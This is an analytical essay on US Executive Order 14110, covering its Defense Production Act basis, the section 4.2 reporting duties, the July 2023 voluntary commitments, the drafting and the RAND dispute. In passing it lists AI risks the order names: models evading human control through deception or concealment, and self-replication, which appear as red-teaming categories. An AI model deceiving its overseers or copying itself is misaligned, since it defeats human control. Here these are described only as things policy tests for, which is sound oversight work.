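# Executive Order 14110: why the 2023 US order on AI chose reporting and guidance instead of licensing

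## The order and the terms needed to judge it

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's main instruction to the US government on artificial intelligence (AI). Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It told the Commerce Department to make companies building the largest AI models report on what they were training, how they were protecting it and what their safety tests had found. It also told agencies to write guidance on testing and securing such models. It did not require developers to get a licence, meaning a public body's permission, before training or releasing a model.

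The order's official text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 printed pages, and the reporting duty for developers fits on one of them. Much of the rest concerns health care, intellectual property, visas for AI specialists, the labelling of AI-made content and civil rights. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarises these provisions section by section.

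### What a president can do by order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for Congress, explains that lawyers nonetheless accept the power as part of the office. Presidents have used it for matters as small as setting up advisory committees and as large as ending racial discrimination in the armed forces.

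An executive order has legal force only if it rests on a power the president already has under the Constitution or an act of Congress. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President’s Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* quotes Justice Hugo Black's statement of this rule in the 1952 Supreme Court decision that stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. A president who wants to regulate a new industry therefore needs an existing statute that covers it. To require the reports, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing in the week of the signing, noticed that the order cited the Act as a whole rather than a particular provision. They thought the most likely basis was the section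 that lets a president obtain information for studies of the defence industry. That section naturally supports a duty to report, but it is much less clear whether any part of the Act could have supported a licensing requirement.

Presidents address orders mainly to officials, so Biden's reporting duty worked in two steps. He told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies, and the Secretary was then to impose that requirement. A developer challenging the duty in court would probably have sued the department, because the Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which judges review agency decisions, does not let them directly review the president's own acts.

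A president also cannot use an executive order to spend more than Congress has appropriated. The order's definition of "agency" left out the independent regulatory agencies, which Biden could only encourage to take part. Section 13 gave nobody a right to enforce the order against the government, so a citizen who thought the Commerce Department was neglecting its task could not have used the order to sue.

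Orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule requiring federal contractors to tell their workers that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush introduced the rule, Bill Clinton revoked it, George W. Bush restored it, and Barack Obama revoked it again. An order also may not achieve its aim even while the president who signed it is in office. Obama ordered the first step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week, but the facility was still open in 2024.

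### From a promise to a licence

Much of the argument over Order 14110 is about which regulatory tool it should have used, and people on all sides use the tools' names loosely. This section therefore follows an invented company, Tamarack, which is about to train a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time).

If Tamarack's chief executive makes a voluntary commitment at the White House to have outside experts test the model before release, and the company later skips the test, it will have to explain itself but usually won't have broken any new legal duty. Seven companies made such commitments in July 2023. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test the security of their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks with governments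 and one another, and to guard their unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output, so stealing a copy of them is effectively stealing the model.

Voluntary agreements are still in use. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

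Guidance is a public body's written account of good practice. Its main author here is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards and does not regulate. Tamarack can follow all, some or none of NIST's advice on testing. NIST had already published a general guide to managing the risks of AI in January 2023, and EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) calls that guide voluntary. Guidance can later become compulsory, however. Biden's order told officials to work the same guide into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and then to take steps towards making some or all of those guidelines compulsory. The order contained no matching instruction for the developers of large models.

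Under a reporting duty, Tamarack must by law tell the government certain facts, but it remains free to proceed whatever those facts are. Suppose it reports that its testers got the model to help them plan a biological attack, and that it will release the model on Friday. That report would satisfy the duty. The government would be better informed, but it would need some other legal power to stop the release.

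Under a reporting duty alone, the government has to rely on what Tamarack tells it. In an audit, someone from outside the company examines its records, and perhaps the model, and compares them with what the company has claimed. The consequences of a bad audit depend on the rule behind it, and there may be no rule. The 2026 accord, for example, includes outside auditors because the companies agreed to have them. The ladder from promise to licence is therefore a simplification, since a company can accept demanding scrutiny that no law requires.

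Under a licence, Tamarack may not train the model, or may not release it, until a public body gives permission, which that body may refuse or later withdraw. Pre-approval is a type of licence that covers one particular model or release, as with a new medicine. Both require the company to satisfy the government before it acts, whereas under every weaker tool the company can act first, and the government has to find a reason and a legal power to interfere.

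Licensing also requires a regulator competent to grant licences. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warned that a licensing scheme would need a dedicated agency, criteria for who may hold a licence, and standards for testing models before they reach the market. These would take months or years to build, and the scheme might favour a few rich companies. The brief can sometimes be used to argue against licensing, but it found many of the same difficulties with disclosure, auditing and registration, which puts a company or model on an official list. The article behind the brief, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), therefore examines the feasibility of all four tools.

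### What sections 4.1 and 4.2 asked for

Biden's order used guidance and reporting. Section 4.1, on guidance, gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, among other things. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or behave dangerously. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools for testing whether a model could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

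Section 4.2 dealt with reports, and its reach depended on a new term, the "dual-use foundation model". The definition has several parts, and a model must meet all of them:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from the data itself without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
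- It is useful across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control by deception or concealment.

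Safeguards do not take a model outside the definition. If Tamarack trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens, the model still counts, because the definition covers what it could do without those refusals. This is a sensible way to describe danger but an awkward legal test, since a developer may not know what its model can do until well after training. Covington found it unclear how the government would decide which models qualified, and advised companies to ask. The order postponed the problem by telling the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting threshold for most models was training that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

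The duty fell on companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models and also on those showing an intent to develop one. Tamarack would therefore have had to report before it had a model at all, and to go on reporting. Section 4.2(a) asked for the following:

- Training: any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such a model, with the physical and digital protections around the training process.
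- Weights: who owns them, who possesses them, and what the company does to protect them.
- Tests: how the model performed in red-teaming based on NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, for instance by reducing a danger that the tests exposed.

NIST had not yet written its guidance when Biden signed the order. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: helping non-state groups seeking biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model copying or spreading itself.

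The order required developers to report red-teaming results, but not to run the tests. Its interim clause covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had run no tests on self-replication would have had no results on it to send. Summaries often go further than the text. Covington wrote that the order "requires red-teaming", which is understandable because a duty to report results assumes that there will be some.

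The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a set of linked machines powerful enough to train such models, to report its existence, location and total computing power. This gave the government a second way to monitor the industry, because a company might disclose little about its next model but would still need a cluster to train it.

Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The rules would require these companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could be used in malicious cyber activity, and to make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. A cloud company would also have to bar a foreign reseller from offering its services unless the reseller supplied the required reports. This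 was the closest section 4.2 came to a prohibition, but it was a condition about reporting, and nobody had to approve the training run.

Section 4.2 sets no test that a developer's model must pass. Tamarack would have had to report bad results and describe whatever it had done about them, but no score would have barred the model from release. The section also sets no waiting period, so the company could have filed its report and started training the same afternoon, and it gives no official the power to consent or refuse.

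### The main dates

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make their voluntary commitments. The White House announces that it is preparing an executive order.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes it.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and executives of six AI companies sign the voluntary accord.

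The later order most similar to Biden's is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued in June 2026. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) stresses that the order compels no company to share information about its latest models. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Section 4.2 of Biden's order has no such disclaimer, but it doesn't require developers to seek permission either.

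Biden's order required companies to send the government information, but not to submit the model itself for review before release. Under Trump's framework, developers can choose to give the government access to the model for a limited time. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the new framework as a close copy of the requirement Trump had revoked, but these differences make the resemblance looser than that.

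### The positions in dispute

The drafters argued that the government should find out what developers were building, and help settle how to test it, before deciding whether to forbid anything. Advocates of licensing replied that a dangerous model may do harm once it is released, so a public body must be able to refuse permission beforehand. Critics who thought the order went too far said that officials were writing rules before they understood the problem, a habit that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* calls "Ready! Fire! Aim!" Others, whether or not they favoured licensing, thought the order did too little because it relied on the companies' own tests and the next president could revoke it.

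## How the order was written inside the White House

Biden's staff wrote Order 14110 over roughly seven months, between a demonstration of the chatbot ChatGPT in the Oval Office in early April 2023 and the signing on 30 October. Most of what the public knows about the drafting comes from officials who spoke to reporters at the time and had an interest in showing that the president was working hard on AI. They gave plenty of dates, meetings and anecdotes but rarely said who wrote which clause. The most bitter argument about the drafting is over which clauses, if any, the research institute RAND wrote.

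### April to June 2023

*From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a CNN report by Diamond from that June, describes the demonstration, in which an aide asked ChatGPT to summarise a Supreme Court case about the Delaware River and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, was in the room with his deputy Bruce Reed and the president's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar. The meeting also dealt with cybersecurity and jobs. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports that Biden saw AI-made pictures of himself and his dog that month, and fake videos of himself. These images and videos seem to have affected the order. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to make the labelling of AI-made content a priority, and the order directed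 the Commerce Department to write guidance on it.

The staff had earlier work to build on. In October 2022 the White House had published the nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its five principles were that automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect people's data, come with notice and an explanation, and leave people a human alternative. NIST published its general guide to AI risk in January 2023. Even so, people who had advised the White House told Diamond they had worried that it was paying too little attention to AI before ChatGPT became famous.

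Others were making a security argument. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House until 2022. In March 2023, he told a Senate committee that commercial companies, often outside the government's national security frameworks, were driving AI development, and that the expertise needed to assess the technology was concentrated in the private sector (Matheny 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). If he was right, the government had reason to want companies to report what they were building.

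On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and Biden dropped by. The White House readout (2023) lists three main topics: how open the companies were with policymakers and the public about their systems, how to evaluate those systems, and how to secure them against attack. Section 4.2 of the order later required reports on much the same subjects, so officials had settled on what they wanted to know long before they made reporting mandatory.

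From the spring, senior officials met two or three times a week under the direction of Zients's office, where Reed was deputy. Diamond reports that they were listing existing regulations that might apply to AI and looking for gaps. They accepted that some problems, including those of the core technology, would need legislation, but thought they could begin with executive action. Zients said they had to measure time in weeks and "pull every lever we have".

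Officials disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT's Riskiness Splits Biden Administration on EU's AI Rules*, which summarises press reporting from May 2023, describes a split over the rules the European Union was preparing for products such as ChatGPT. Some White House and Commerce Department officials supported the EU's strong measures. National security officials and some in the State Department feared that aggressive regulation would put the United States at a competitive disadvantage.

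This is close to the reverse of the split one might expect, in which security officials want control and the department responsible for business resists it. The quarrel was about European law, so it does not show what each camp thought of the later reporting duty. But both camps could have accepted such a duty fairly easily, since it gave the government information about dangerous models without delaying the companies that made them.

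In June, Biden met researchers and civil society groups in San Francisco. He also discussed AI over lunch with Barack Obama that month. Landers and Barr report, citing Obama's aides, that Obama "helped draft" the policy, but the work the aides described was advice and diplomacy. Obama met AI executives and pressed them on national security and discrimination, talked to academics and advocates, and discussed regulation with congressional leaders, including Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Zients called Obama's advice critical. Nobody quoted in the article connects Obama with a particular provision.

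### The July commitments

The seven companies that came to the White House on 21 July signed up to eight commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text, which is more detailed than the publicity around it. The companies agreed to:

- have people inside and outside the company red-team their models;
- work towards sharing information about dangers with governments and one another;
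- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
- reward outsiders who find flaws;
- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
- give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

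Some of these are specific enough to check, such as running a reward scheme for reported flaws. The last two would be very hard to break.

The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released, and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models. A company could therefore sign without promising to red-team a product it was already selling. Ee and O'Brien, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models notable.

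Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, signed in September. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model. Under the July wording, a company some way behind OpenAI could have signed without ever having a model in scope.

The red-teaming commitment was the closest thing to a first draft of section 4.2. It listed five areas for special attention: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; self-replication; and risks to society such as bias. The order's interim reporting rule kept narrower versions of the first four and dropped bias. NIST could have restored it, since the order's definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs, but the compulsory reports were initially about security.

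The White House presented the commitments as a step toward law, not a substitute for it. The July text called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered the same issues. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), from the White House, called them a bridge to government action. A senior official had also told Diamond that the government would use "appropriate methods" to ensure that companies kept their word.

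Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments or to tell the public about them. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Apple had become the 16th signatory that July. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

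These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security and nothing about it on its website would get zero. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and publishing details of security measures could help attackers, but outsiders could not tell which companies were careful. Section 4.2 partly addressed this by having companies describe their defences to the government, which did not have to publish the descriptions. Wang and colleagues point out that Trump's revocation of the order did not undo the commitments.

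### August to October 2023

The White House had announced in July that an order was coming, so outside groups now had something definite to lobby over. On 3 August the Center for American Progress (2023) and eight other groups, including the NAACP, asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies, their contractors and the recipients of their grants. They wanted no exemption for the police or the national security agencies. They asked for agencies' plans within 90 days, full implementation within a year, and a White House council to coordinate the work. They also warned that neither NIST's framework nor guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to run themselves, would be enough without a binding order.

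Business groups objected within days. The US Chamber of Commerce told Axios that such requirements would be overly burdensome and, without guidance on how to carry them out, difficult to enforce. Jordan Crenshaw, the Chamber's senior vice president for technology, said in Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023) that a binding Blueprint would not help American competitiveness and would go back on what the White House said at its launch.

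More than 60 signatories, including three large trade unions, repeated the demand in a second letter from the Center for American Progress (2023) on 5 September. In October, a group of Democrats in Congress made the same demand, according to the Office of Senator Markey.

The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported the July commitments, highlighted the testing of dangerous capabilities, and expressed hope that binding measures would follow. Some people who shared the center's concern about catastrophic risk wanted a licensing system, which senators were by then proposing.

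Biden asked his Cabinet for recommendations, and the Commerce and Homeland Security departments led on those concerning national security. On Thursday 26 October, he went through the order with his aides in the Oval Office. Boak and O'Brien report that the meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine and the election of a new House speaker. Reed also told them that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a murderous AI. The story has often been repeated, but Reed said Biden was already worried about AI. Biden signed the order on Monday 30 October.

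### What each group got

| Who | What they pressed for | What the order contained |
|---|---|---|
| National security officials | Protection against misuse, without rules that would hold back US companies | Reports on the largest models, on computing clusters and on foreign customers of cloud companies |
| Researchers worried about catastrophic risk | Binding measures on dangerous capabilities | A duty to report test results, with no duty to run the tests |
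| Civil rights groups | A binding Blueprint for all agencies, and a White House council | The council, and an instruction to OMB to require certain practices when agencies use AI in ways that affect rights or safety |
| Trade unions | Attention to harm at work, and the binding Blueprint | A study of AI's effects on jobs, and principles for employers |
| Companies and business groups | No binding Blueprint, and no loss of competitiveness | No licence or approval for models, and easier visas for AI specialists |

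The civil rights groups' success is the hardest to judge. They got their council, which Reed convened three months after the signing, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). On the Blueprint, they got a version of what they had said would not be enough. Section 10 of the order directed OMB to write guidance requiring agencies to follow minimum practices, some of them taken from the Blueprint, such as giving people notice and checking for discrimination. This gave the Blueprint some force, but OMB would decide the details, and the guidance would not apply to AI in national security systems, which the order left to a separate memorandum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, told Boak and O'Brien that law enforcement's use of AI, including at the border, was among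 the government's biggest difficulties. The order largely deferred this issue, asking the attorney general for a report on AI in policing and the courts.

Politico's reporters took the order's size as a sign of trouble. Political Wire quotes their view that the "111-page laundry list" suggested an effort to "paper over" tension between rival factions, some with influence in the Democratic Party. (The count is of the White House's typescript, which is much longer than the printed version.)

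This is partly right, but the order's length is weak evidence for it. Most of the demands did not conflict, so the drafters could satisfy them by writing more. They could, for example, include both a rule about how a welfare agency uses software and a requirement for reports on biological weapons tests. The staff had also spent the spring looking for every existing power that might apply to AI, and an order telling dozens of agencies to use their powers would be long whether or not the president's supporters agreed with each other.

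The disagreements are easier to see in what the order postponed. The drafters put off the rules for national security systems. They also put off deciding what to do about models whose weights anyone can download, and asked the Commerce Department to consult and report on the question. It divides people who fear misuse from people who fear a few companies controlling the technology. The drafters also treated some subjects as more urgent than others. An official told reporters that the order's deadlines ran from 90 days to a year, with the earliest for safety and security. Concerns about safety and security also led to the order's main new duty on AI developers, while the civil rights provisions applied mostly to the government itself.

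### The dispute over RAND

RAND is a research institute in California that does much of its work for the US government. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write the order. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about this in September 2024. According to Cruz, Politico had found that a senior RAND information scientist and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duty. Cruz added that, a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting.

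A RAND spokesperson, as paraphrased in the letter, described its work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz dismissed this as an attempt to minimise RAND's work. The two accounts are closer than they sound. Recommendations to a government office often include suggested wording, which RAND could regard as a proposal and a reporter could reasonably see as a draft. Comparing RAND's text with the final order would settle the matter, but neither Cruz nor RAND supplied a comparison.

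As further evidence of RAND's influence, Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. Alstott (2023) made them in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, testimony given on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before the signing. By then the White House had been working on the order for months. If the recommendations match the order, RAND may have shaped it, or Alstott may have been telling senators what RAND already knew the White House favoured.

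The July commitments are a better guide to where RAND could have influenced the order. Red-teaming for biological and cyber dangers and the protection of model weights were already White House policy in July, whoever first suggested them. The commitments did not include legal requirements, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations or the reports on computing clusters, so those are the most likely places where RAND's drafts changed the order, if they changed it at all.

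Cruz's larger charge was about the money and motives behind the order, which he argued protected established AI companies and gave officials a way to control speech. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for its AI work, and Matheny was one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic. These links are a fair subject for questions, but the letter wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, though Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The reporting duty fell on developers of the very largest models, so it did not obviously favour them, though it could be seen as a first step towards rules that only they could afford to follow. Section 4.2 did not let officials decide what a model could output.

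The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used papers released that year under the Freedom of Information Act to show how Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, under an arrangement authorised by federal statute. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

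The papers therefore document a hire made before Matheny went to RAND. The newspaper connects Buchanan most closely with the policy of restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Its article does not report a RAND draft of section 4, and Matheny had left the White House about 16 months before Biden signed the order.

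## The drafters' case for reporting and guidance

White House officials had to defend the clauses of section 4, whoever first suggested them. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, gave the fullest defence. Prabhakar, the science adviser, did most of the explaining about tests. Reed told Boak and O'Brien how "impressed and alarmed" Biden was by the technology, but his remarks were not about which legal tool to use.

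The officials gave their reasons piecemeal, in testimony, speeches and interviews. Together they make an argument with five premises:

1. Private companies pay for frontier AI, so the government knows less about it than it knew about nuclear or space technology.
2. Nobody yet had reliable ways to test whether a model was safe.
3. Congress was not passing AI laws, so the White House had to use the powers it already had.
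4. Common safety standards can make a technology advance faster.
5. The most powerful systems would arrive under a later administration, which would need institutions ready to deal with them.

On this view, the government should demand information, publish guidance and leave harder decisions until it knew more.

Prabhakar spoke publicly about testing and the need for legislation in August and September 2023, while the staff were still writing the order. Buchanan was comparing AI with nuclear and space technology by March 2024. He made the argument about standards in December 2024, and the argument about preparing for later systems as he left office and afterwards. He may already have believed all of this in 2023, as Matheny had told senators in March 2023 that the expertise was in private hands. But Buchanan made the later arguments as an official defending a finished record, so they are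 weaker evidence of why the drafters chose reporting and guidance.

One reason in 2023 was speed. Biden thought the government had dealt with social media too late, and Zients told Boak and O'Brien that the president wanted to move at least as fast as the technology. The White House could write an order in months, far sooner than anyone could set up a licensing agency.

### A technology the government did not pay for

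Buchanan developed the comparison with earlier technologies at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he says that the Defense Department funded nuclear weapons, space technology, radar and the early microprocessor, and that this funding helped officials understand and shape them. Frontier AI was privately funded, so officials had lost both advantages, and the government had "very little control over what companies put out". Buchanan did not regret the private funding, since taxpayers were getting the technology without paying for it.

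Spending figures support his argument. In Brookings' *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024), Prabhakar said that the federal government spent three or four billion dollars a year on AI research, and that the computing for a single leading model by then cost in the billion-dollar range.

Both officials acknowledged, however, that the government had backed AI research since the 1960s, and in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan conceded that the railways had also been a largely private revolution. Still, he was right about the models covered by section 4.2, which officials had not commissioned and could not learn much about from their own files.

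Buchanan described a loss of both knowledge and control, but reports make up only for the lost knowledge. Somebody who wanted licensing could accept everything he said about funding and still conclude that the government should recover some control by requiring permission. Nuclear power fits his argument poorly, because the government understood reactors very well when Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, and Congress still required those companies to get licences.

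Two weeks after the signing, in remarks published with Cuéllar and Prabhakar's *The Future of AI Governance* (2023), Prabhakar raised the further difficulty that capable models were becoming cheap. The company MosaicML had spent $450,000 on a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost over $4 million, and people were adapting free models to special tasks for as little as $100. She said that monitoring very heavy computing use would alert officials when somebody was training a new frontier model. Officials would learn little about the cheap models from this monitoring, or from a licence that applied only to the largest developers.

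### Tests that barely existed

Prabhakar compared AI in 2023 with medicine before clinical trials. In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming 'fast'* (2023), she recalled a time when a salesman could sell a powder or syrup that might cure the customer or kill him. With clinical trials, doctors learned enough about a drug to use it, even without understanding everything it did inside the body. In her view, AI needed something similar, and by that November developers had made "only the barest beginning". Users had broken the safeguards on many models within days or weeks of release.

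This was a fair description of the science, and it is probably the best of the drafters' reasons. An official who must approve or refuse a model needs a test to base the decision on. Without one, the official might approve everything, refuse everything or go by the company's reputation. *AI Regulatory Alignment*, the Stanford brief, had warned of much the same problem. NIST was not well placed to solve it quickly, either. Hendrix (2024) asked Prabhakar whether NIST had the money, in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar*, and she said that it would need much more.

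Immature tests also weaken the case for reporting. If nobody knows how to measure a danger, a company's report that it found none is not very reassuring. The drafters could answer that officials would learn which tests work by seeing results from several companies. That is a sensible reason to collect reports, but it supports using them for research rather than for protection.

The history of medicine doesn't quite fit the drafters' conclusion, because Congress did not wait for good trials before requiring evidence that new drugs were safe. In 1938, after a liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people, it required manufacturers to submit such evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The British tuberculosis trial that historians often call the first modern randomised trial came out ten years later. The FDA check was crude, and a drug could go on sale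 if the agency did not object in time. Prabhakar herself told the Brookings audience that it is ultimately the government's role to say whether a drug is safe and effective.

She did give Hendrix a reason to treat models differently from drugs. A drug has a particular use, whereas a language model might give medical advice or suggest new forms of poetry, and it could be safe enough for one but not the other. This is a good objection to certifying a general-purpose model as "safe", but it is less persuasive about the dangers in section 4.2. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the use its developer intended matters little.

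Some possible rules did not depend on better tests of what models can do. For example, the government could have required developers to guard their model weights, using what security experts already knew about protecting valuable files. Buchanan gave a legal reason for not requiring more secure systems, saying in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview*, from June 2024, "We don't have those authorities right now."

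### Waiting for Congress

The officials never presented the order as a substitute for legislation. Six weeks before the signing, Prabhakar told a House subcommittee that more laws would be necessary (*Testimony of Arati Prabhakar*, 2023). In August she had told the Associated Press that even well-meaning companies could go only so far because they had to compete, which is an argument for making at least some duties compulsory. Buchanan said that the day after signing the order, Biden met four senators in the Oval Office to discuss legislation. By the following June he saw little movement on bills, and blamed a crowded agenda and an election year.

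Congress had not created a licensing system, and a president has little power to create one alone. In an opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one speaker praised Congress for a "measured first do no harm approach" and said it had "wisely" not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. The speaker regarded the absence of a law as a deliberate decision that Biden was going around.

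Congress's inaction also cannot show that the drafters wanted a licence and had to settle for less. In her September testimony, Prabhakar asked for authorities and resources for agencies, and named privacy and the protection of children online as subjects for legislation. She did not ask for a power to approve models. Buchanan's comments to the Washington AI Network suggest that the choice reflected preference as well as constraint. He said that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop" and that he did not want the government to limit AI's potential unduly.

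### Trains and aircraft

At CSIS, Buchanan answered critics who thought safety rules would slow American companies down. "You can go faster when you go safer," he said, citing the railways as evidence. Early trains had many accidents, but after the companies and the government worked together on safety standards, trains ran faster and crashed less. He said the same was true of aviation, and that the rules behind such progress were usually "non-regulatory".

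The first half of this argument is plausible. A train with better brakes can safely travel faster, and passengers are more willing to board an aircraft they think is safe. But neither the rail nor the aviation industry relied on voluntary standards for long.

American railway engineers began with voluntary standards. In the 1880s, their trade association chose a standard type of automatic coupler, which joined cars without a worker having to stand between them, but many companies were slow to fit it. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 made automatic couplers and power brakes compulsory on interstate trains and gave companies until 1900 to comply. In aviation, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 had the Commerce Department license pilots and certify aircraft. Many people in the industry had asked for that law because they thought commercial flying could not grow without it. Today, the Federal Aviation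 Administration must approve the design of a new airliner, which is a clear case of pre-approval.

Buchanan's examples therefore support safety rules, but not his preference for voluntary ones. Aviation is closer to an argument for licensing. The railways suggest a middle course between voluntary rules and licensing. Congress required particular equipment without requiring a permit for each new train, and Biden's order had no equivalent requirement for AI models.

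The railway example supports the drafters on timing. Congress could hardly have required a standard coupler before engineers had designed one that worked, and NIST's guidance might similarly have prepared the way for an AI law. But if voluntary standards are a step toward binding ones, they don't make binding ones unnecessary.

Gregory Allen, who was interviewing Buchanan, suggested a different comparison, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's safety tests. He said these are voluntary, but customers want carmakers to undergo them. The AI Safety Institute's agreements to test models before release could work similarly. But the highway agency also enforces compulsory safety standards for new cars, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others.

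Buchanan's better argument for common standards was that companies did not want 50 sets of them in the United States and 193 around the world. Agreement on how to test a model could save them much duplicated work. Guidance cannot guarantee that agreement, because a state may still pass its own law. California would have required safety tests for the largest models if its governor had not recently vetoed the bill, as Scripps News' *Biden's AI advisor speaks on AI policy, deepfakes, and the use of AI in war* recounts.

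### Was the order "non-regulatory"?

Buchanan described the policy differently on different occasions. In The Cipher Brief's *White House top AI advisor on disinformation, China threats and future of war*, an interview from about March 2024, he explained how the administration would "actually regulate this technology". Existing regulators would deal with AI in fields such as health care, housing and finance, where conduct illegal without AI remained illegal with it. For frontier models, the AI Safety Institute would write guidance, and the administration would use the Defense Production Act to ensure that companies ran the tests they had promised and shared the results. He didn't think a subject as broad as AI should have a single regulator.

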